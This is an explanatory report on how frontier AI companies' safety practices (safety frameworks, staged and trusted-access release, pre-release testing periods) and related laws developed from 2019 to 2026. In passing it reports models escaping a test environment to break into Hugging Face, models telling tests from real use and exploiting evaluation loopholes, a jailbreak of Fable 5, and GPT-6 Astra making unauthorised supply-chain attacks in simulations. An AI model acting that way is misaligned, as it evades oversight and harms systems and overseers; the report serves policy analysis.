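# How safety practices inside AI companies have lasted, weakened or disappeared, and why

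## What counts as a safety practice, and what the public record shows

Since 2019, the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted practices meant to stop those models from doing harm. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish documents about what the models can and cannot do, give risky features to a few users first, and employ teams to work on safety. Several have promised to stop work if their safeguards fall short. Nearly all of these practices began as voluntary company policy. California and the European Union have since made some of them legal duties, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary. Companies can drop voluntary practices, and their record of keeping them since 2019 is mixed.

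A safety practice is a repeated activity or standing rule by which a company tries to prevent harm from its models. A statement of values is something else. "We take safety seriously" rules nothing out, whereas a company can plainly follow or break a rule that outsiders must examine each new model before launch. Over the years a practice can go one of five ways:

- It persists: the company still does it, with about the same scope, timing and consequences.
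- It weakens: the company still does it, but for fewer models, in less time, or with less power to change a decision.
- The company abandons it and puts nothing in its place.
- The company replaces it with something else meant to do the same job.
- The company revives it after a lapse.

The boundary between weakening and replacement is a matter of judgement, since a new rule often does part of the old rule's job.

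A safety practice can weaken while keeping its name. Suppose a company announces "external red-teaming before every major release", meaning that outsiders will deliberately try to make each model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. In the first year, twelve specialists get six weeks with the model, including a version without its safety filters, and report to an executive who can delay the launch. Three years later, two contractors get four days with the finished product, and their report arrives after the launch date is fixed. The announcement is still true, but the testing can no longer change what the company releases, and someone who read only the announcement wouldn't know that. Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and what it does.

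### The companies and the bodies that check them

Six developers supply most of the evidence. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for releasing its Llama models as files that anyone could download. Microsoft builds its own models and sells access to OpenAI's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok.

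All six have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will detect and respond to severe risks in its models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one.

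METR also tests models for some of the developers. Apollo Research, another independent group, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test. Neither group can demand access, so they see only what a company lets them see. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades the companies themselves.

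### Four sets of promises and laws

In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight pledges negotiated by the Biden administration, and eight more companies followed in September, according to a White House (2023) fact sheet. In the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), signatories promised to have staff and outside experts red-team their models, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish a report with each significant release. The other five pledges were to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, study societal risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

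Where the pledges mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than every model on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a weaker model with no report without breaking its pledge. No one has the power to enforce the pledges themselves. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of them called for third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The administration presented the pledges as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

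The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, dealt more directly with severe risks. Sixteen companies signed at first, including all six developers above, with Google signing for DeepMind. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains the text. Each company's framework has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without precautions, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

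The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. There is no regulator and no penalty for breaking the commitments. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about the concern that voluntary pledges might not be enough, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

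The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta must still comply with the Act. Companies that have not signed the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

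artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists dozens of measures in the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. Before release a signatory must write a framework with measurable tiers of risk, evaluate the model against them, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. It also sends a report on the model and an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

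The legal duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

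California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on the companies' own frameworks (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, comply with it, and publicly justify material changes. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any involvement by outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

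A company violates the law simply by failing to follow its own framework, so it can now be penalized for breaking a promise that it once made voluntarily. The maximum penalty is a modest $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly staff analysis of September 2025. The law also leaves the framework's content largely to the developer, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to prefer vague wording. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general design on the ground that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Under this design, the state trusts companies to devise the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims.

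The part of California's SB 53 meant to verify companies' safety practices did badly in an early test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the final text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Assembly's analysis shows that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. New York and Illinois have also enacted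 transparency laws for the most powerful models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

### What each kind of record can prove

Successive versions of a policy are the firmest but narrowest evidence available. They prove what a company had promised on a given date and which words it later changed, but not that anyone followed either version. METR found capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) in the text of nine of the twelve frameworks, but that count doesn't show whether the companies applied them.

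Even the texts can be hard for outsiders to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. Outsiders can establish that the two readings differ, but they would need information about internal decisions to know which one OpenAI's staff had followed.

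System cards, the documents in which a company describes a released model along with its safety tests and safeguards, come closer to showing what the company does. A card proves that the company publicly said it ran a test and got a certain result, but the company chooses what to include. The same is true of companies' reports on their own promises. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the French summit, lists six system cards and names METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes as testers. Readers can check those items against what the testers published. Unsurprisingly, the update doesn't mention any pledge that OpenAI missed or kept late. Cards from 2026 onwards perhaps deserve a little more trust, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

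Staff accounts and leaks can reveal what official documents omit, such as how long a test lasted or who overruled whom. Former employees are more reliable about events they witnessed than about why the leadership acted as it did. Many who speak out left after a dispute, while people who were content mostly keep quiet. A leaked document, if genuine, proves that a rule or warning existed on its date, but the person who leaked it chose which document to release.

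Court papers are often weaker evidence than they look. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven lawsuits in November 2025 claimed OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings. Such filings show only that someone has made the accusation. Sworn testimony and internal messages disclosed under court order are much stronger evidence.

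Scores from outside bodies make it possible to compare companies, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose. A low score may mean that a company's safety practices are poor, or only that it publishes little about them.

### Missing records and changed rules

All four arrangements allow some safety information to be kept from the public. The White House pledges call for companies to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that doing so is responsible. Seoul signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the whole framework and the public gets at most a summary. California lets companies redact trade secrets, and it exempts incident reports and assessments of models used internally from public-records requests.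 The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

A company may therefore run a careful test that nobody outside ever hears about, and a missing record does not prove that the practice is missing. A missing document is stronger evidence when the company had promised it by a set date, but it still proves only that the company failed to publish, not that it failed to test. Officials can face the same lack of information. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

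Changed rules call for similar care. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to alter their approach as the science developed, provided they gave their reasons in public, and policies from 2023 probably needed some correction. In its February 2025 update, for example, OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks its framework covered, and said that a coming revision would incorporate what it had learned. METR's comparison from that December gives three categories for the revised version, and persuasion is not among them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may have concluded that the risk belonged under a different policy, or it may have wanted one fewer obstacle to release, and the two lists don't show which.

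Evidence from outside the text can sometimes settle such a case. It matters whether the company had already published findings that supported the change, and whether another practice took over the old one's function. Timing also matters, because a company that moves a threshold just as a model is about to cross it invites suspicion, even when its stated reason is good.

A safety rule can also become less protective even if its wording stays the same. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A company that still ran its 2023 tests exactly as written would probably catch less with them now than it did then.

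## Staged and restricted release

Tests before a launch can miss dangerous abilities, so some companies also limit who may use a new model at first. Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, by model size, user group or capability, so that the company can notice harm before it expands access. At each step it withholds something, such as the larger versions of the model, the weights, or answers on a dangerous subject. It watches what early users do and what outside researchers find. Ideally it has decided in advance which findings would make it continue the release, pause it or reverse it. The company loses sales in the meantime and risks a rival reaching the market first.

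A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user or withdraw the model, but once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Weights can also leak during an early stage of release. In 2022, before publishing the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI offered the model as a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also reports that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, which gives an idea of how long a stage needs to last to be useful.

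### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version 8% of that size.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It conceded that some researchers could already reproduce its model, and said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI announced its plan to release the model in stages only in May, when it published the next larger version and called the practice "staged release".

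| Date (2019) | Version released | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Much less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | No attempts at malicious use found so far, and several beneficial uses |
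| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing to readers than the previous size, and no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between stages, four universities and institutes studied versions not yet released to the public. Cornell researchers showed people news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked some of the samples. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Groups at Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

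The propaganda and detection results were bad news, but neither delayed the final release. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could change its plan, but it had not said how bad the findings would have to be. It also compared the full model with the version it had released most recently. On Cornell's ten-point credibility scale the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase looked small. This kind of comparison favours release at nearly every stage, because each increase can be small even when the total is large.

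By then, holding back the full model protected little. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations had released larger language models by November. OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Others followed its example for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their news-writing model Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

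Some researchers had dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. The publicity charge is hard to settle from the outside. OpenAI got a lot of attention, but a stunt would hardly have needed nine months of research with partners, some of which produced unwelcome results.

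### From downloads to an API

In June 2020 OpenAI switched to offering its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which lets developers send text to a model on the company's servers and receive its reply without ever holding the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, most smaller companies could not afford to run such large models themselves, and it could respond to misuse by changing or ending someone's access. It began with a private beta and reviewed every application built with the API before launch, asking how open-ended the product was and who would use it.

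OpenAI ended GPT-2's staged release by publishing the weights. GPT-3's release had no such stage, so the temporary delay became a permanent restriction. OpenAI's safety argument and its need for revenue both favoured keeping the weights private, which probably explains why API-only access has outlasted the rest of the 2019 approach to release.

OpenAI learned about the misuse of GPT-3 during the private phase. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not expected to be common. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation but encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because it feared long fake articles, until a pilot study suggested that the caps had little effect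 on violations. This experience is probably the best argument for staged release in the early record, although it rests on the company's own account, and OpenAI had not yet published statistics on such incidents. By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list, saying it was now more confident of catching misuse.

OpenAI released ChatGPT directly to the public that November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry spent the following years relying on guardrails instead of withholding models. Companies tested a model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, documented it and released it. Meta went further by making its Llama models downloadable, which meant giving up control over later access.

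In a later, undated statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes its 2019 decision on GPT-2 as "outsized caution". The statement sets out a policy of iterative deployment, under which OpenAI releases each system widely and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. The stages in 2019 were four sizes of one model, whereas under iterative deployment each new model is a stage and the general public takes the place of the early testers. This works if each model is only a modest step beyond the last and the harm it does is tolerable. OpenAI foresaw exceptions and mentioned limiting a risky model to trusted users.

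API-only access replaced staged release by model size, and then the limits on who could use the API weakened. The company still held the weights and could monitor users and cut them off.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model could find software flaws, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

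OpenAI had wanted time to find out whether GPT-2 was really dangerous, whereas Anthropic believed it had already seen the danger and wanted time for repairs. Anthropic also named a condition for wider access, which OpenAI had never quite done. It needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model. But it set no measurable standard for those safeguards, so outsiders could not tell when it had met the condition.

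On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, said that general release would require highly robust safeguards which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the company had grown more confident in its guardrails. Yet Anthropic later said that governments and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, so some version of them must have existed on 2 June. The earlier announcement may have referred to better safeguards, since it described them as both strong and precise.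 Fable's were fairly blunt, and Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found them too broad. A less charitable explanation is that the company wanted its best model on sale. Nolan notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier.

In June, Anthropic released one model as two products. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are identical except for their safeguards. Fable uses automatic filters called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. It then refuses these requests or passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. By Anthropic's early figures, at least 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to Opus. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks these filters, to the vetted partners. The public therefore got access to nearly all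 of the model's capabilities nine weeks after the first announcement, with restrictions remaining only on the subjects that had prompted them.

### Trusted access and GPT-6 Astra

Trusted access schemes reserve a model's riskiest capabilities for vetted users. OpenAI had one running by the spring of 2026, and at first it deliberately admitted more people than Anthropic did. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive security work, to thousands of developers while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to selected organisations. With its next model, OpenAI divided users more finely. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its usual refusals, and verified developers could use it more freely for tasks such as analysing malware. OpenAI offered a limited preview of a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical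 infrastructure, who might need it to stage authorised attacks on their own systems.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, but by September his company was imposing a similar restriction on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had concluded that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. On 3 September, it released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get access "in the coming days". The most advanced cyber functions went to a small group of testers, with a wider programme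 for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to come later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the rollout resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

Organisations got a far shorter head start than in the earlier cases. A few days may be enough to find out whether the safeguards misfire, but they give a company little time to repair its software and outside researchers almost no time to study anything. The limit on cyber functions is more substantial. It is also likely to hinder some of the people it is meant to help, because OpenAI expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

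Anthropic has since made its own arrangement more permanent. On 6 October it opened a three-tier access programme to applications from security professionals, and said the tiers would also cover future models. The public can therefore no longer expect to receive advanced cyber capability after a delay.

Both companies choose who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead, partly because researchers who rely on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but for now vetted users depend on the developer's goodwill.

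### The government steps in

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department used export controls, the rules that govern sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

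The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so what prompted it is known mainly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. By its account, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and the flaws it found were minor, already known ones that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

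The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the models returned on 1 July.

The order to Anthropic seemed inconsistent with the administration's official policy. An executive order that same month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that developers now face licensing in practice. It is hard for a developer to treat a request from officials as voluntary when they have just shown that they can have a rival's product taken off the market.

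These interventions also protect against different risks than staged release does. Trusted access depends on people's work and security arrangements, while the June order restricted access by nationality. The order shut out foreign defenders whom Anthropic had vetted, and the way Anthropic complied shut out the American ones too.

### Why restriction came back

Demonstrated cyber capability is the best-supported cause. In 2019 the feared harm was mostly conjecture, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of it. In 2026 Anthropic could point to particular flaws, such as a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, which the maintainers then patched. People with no stake in Anthropic had also noticed the change. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, on how AI-written reports of security flaws had abruptly gone from laughable to real. The restrictions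 also fit this explanation, since both companies released most of their models' abilities quickly and held back the dangerous ones. OpenAI had favoured broader access in the spring, but became stricter once it judged that its own model had dangerous cyber abilities.

Any such lead is short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards. Withholding GPT-2 became pointless after a few months because others had replicated it, and replication still limits what one cautious company can achieve. Unlike with GPT-2, though, a delay now can have a lasting benefit, because flaws repaired during it stay repaired.

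State pressure clearly caused the June withdrawal and the limited initial release of GPT-5.6. It explains less about the original decision on Mythos. Anthropic was already talking to US officials in April, but the executive order and the export controls came two months later. OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its own safety framework. By September, any developer planning a launch had to consider a possible recall, which must have made a cautious rollout more attractive.

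There is little evidence that fear of liability led to these restrictions. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to fear being blamed for a major cyberattack, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited legal exposure when announcing them. Scarce computing power is a more plausible reason, because a small group of users needs less of it. Once their free credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million they received. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50. The drop would fit a model that had become cheaper to run, though Anthropic may simply have wanted a lower price for a mass market.

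Critics put more weight on marketing. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a seven-year routine of "Scare, hype, release" and notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all later at Anthropic, co-wrote the original GPT-2 announcement. He adds that the world did not end after Mythos and that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply. The absence of a catastrophe proves little, since the public never had the unrestricted model and a successful restriction would have had the same result. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by The Decoder, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be warranted in this case. In his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

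Glasswing also gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to the model, with up to $100 million in free usage for participants, which was expensive but a good way to win customers. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to go nine weeks without public sales, and commercial interest seems to explain the end of the restriction better than its beginning.

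Anthropic launched Fable with a limit designed to make it less helpful to people building advanced AI systems, without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* objected that Anthropic was hindering possible competitors, and developers protested loudly. Anthropic soon agreed to notify users whenever the limit applied, but kept the limit.

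## Safety testing before release

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models in 2026 because of what they had found in tests. Testing before a release has five steps, which often overlap:

1. The company's own staff measure the model's dangerous abilities. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 350 questions about virology experiments and 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, among many other tests.
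2. Human red-teamers, often specialists in a field such as biology or hacking, attack the model.
3. Programs do the same automatically and in far greater numbers.
4. Outside organisations run their own evaluations, sometimes on a version that refuses fewer requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
5. The company tests the final version with its safeguards switched on, because engineers go on changing both during the earlier steps.

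A fixed launch date puts most pressure on outside testing and on tests of the final model, because both come late. Outsiders usually get a model only when it is nearly finished, and nobody can test the final version until it exists. To save time, a company can give testers a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, and hope that the finished model behaves the same way. Testers can also cut back on elicitation, which means using better tools, better prompts or more attempts to draw out a model's full ability. A rushed test of dangerous abilities is therefore likely to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-5.5's system card that its results are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

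### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. It compared this with GPT-4, which testers had for up to six months before its launch in March 2023. One source recalled that dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Another, who knew about the testing of the then unreleased o3 model, said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and blamed the demand for faster releases.

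Former staff also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for some misuse tests, training them further on specialised data to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. Outsource Accelerator reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment. Another former employee said it was bad practice for the company to release a different model from the one it had evaluated.

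OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to Windows Central, OpenAI also said that automation had allowed it to shorten testing. The dispute was therefore more about whether testing had become worse than about whether it had become shorter.

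### The published testing periods

Published documents allow a partial check of the newspaper's account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed and quotes their reports. The author compiled the list with Claude and spot-checked it, so a few entries could be wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gives the same dates for its GPT-5.5 test as OpenAI does, and Anthropic confirms when Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

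| Model and release | Tester | Period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | First access to launch, on several unfinished versions |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
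| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Working period |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Working period, with first access 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week | Time available for evaluation |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Working period |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
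| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | First access to launch was 12 days, and testing was shorter |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Access to two checkpoints |

These figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4's seven months include time that OpenAI spent finding testers, and OpenAI didn't state in the system card how long any of them had the model. An access window is the time during which a tester can use a model, and the tester may work for only part of it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. The amount of work also depends on the number of testers. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, though it was hardly an independent tester because it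 was OpenAI's largest investor. Companies and testers may also report the length of the same test differently. OpenAI reported that METR worked on o3 for 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted only weekdays.

GPT-4o is an example of a long period of safety testing that ended in a rush. Outside red-teamers had early versions for about ten weeks before the launch, but Windows Central cites a 2024 report that OpenAI left its safety team little time for the final tests and sent out invitations to the launch party before the team had run them.

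Allowing for those differences, the record supports part of the Financial Times account. OpenAI gave METR about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, months before the article appeared. The account fits o3 less well, since METR had three weeks, although other testers may have had less. METR still considered that short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model act on its own, and expected better performance with more effort to draw out the model's abilities. Testing time did not decline steadily afterwards, since GPT-5 got more than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 then got less than GPT-5. Anthropic's testing periods were just as short, and it described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as made at "fairly short notice".

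The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Among the tests since GPT-4o, only METR's test of GPT-5 might have lasted that long. There were exactly 20 weekdays between METR's first access on 10 July and the launch on 7 August, but METR had preliminary results by 1 August, and it is unclear whether it kept access until the launch. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays. A shorter test doesn't automatically breach the Code, which describes what is usually appropriate, and an update to a familiar model may need less time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, also uses a figure of 20 business days, but applies it only to substantially novel systems.

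miclchen could include only tests with a published duration, and for some later models the public knows what testers received but not for how long. In the case of GPT-6 Astra, at least part of the outside evidence came out after the launch. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the first customers got the model, AISI reported that in simulations it made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

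### Deeper access in a short time

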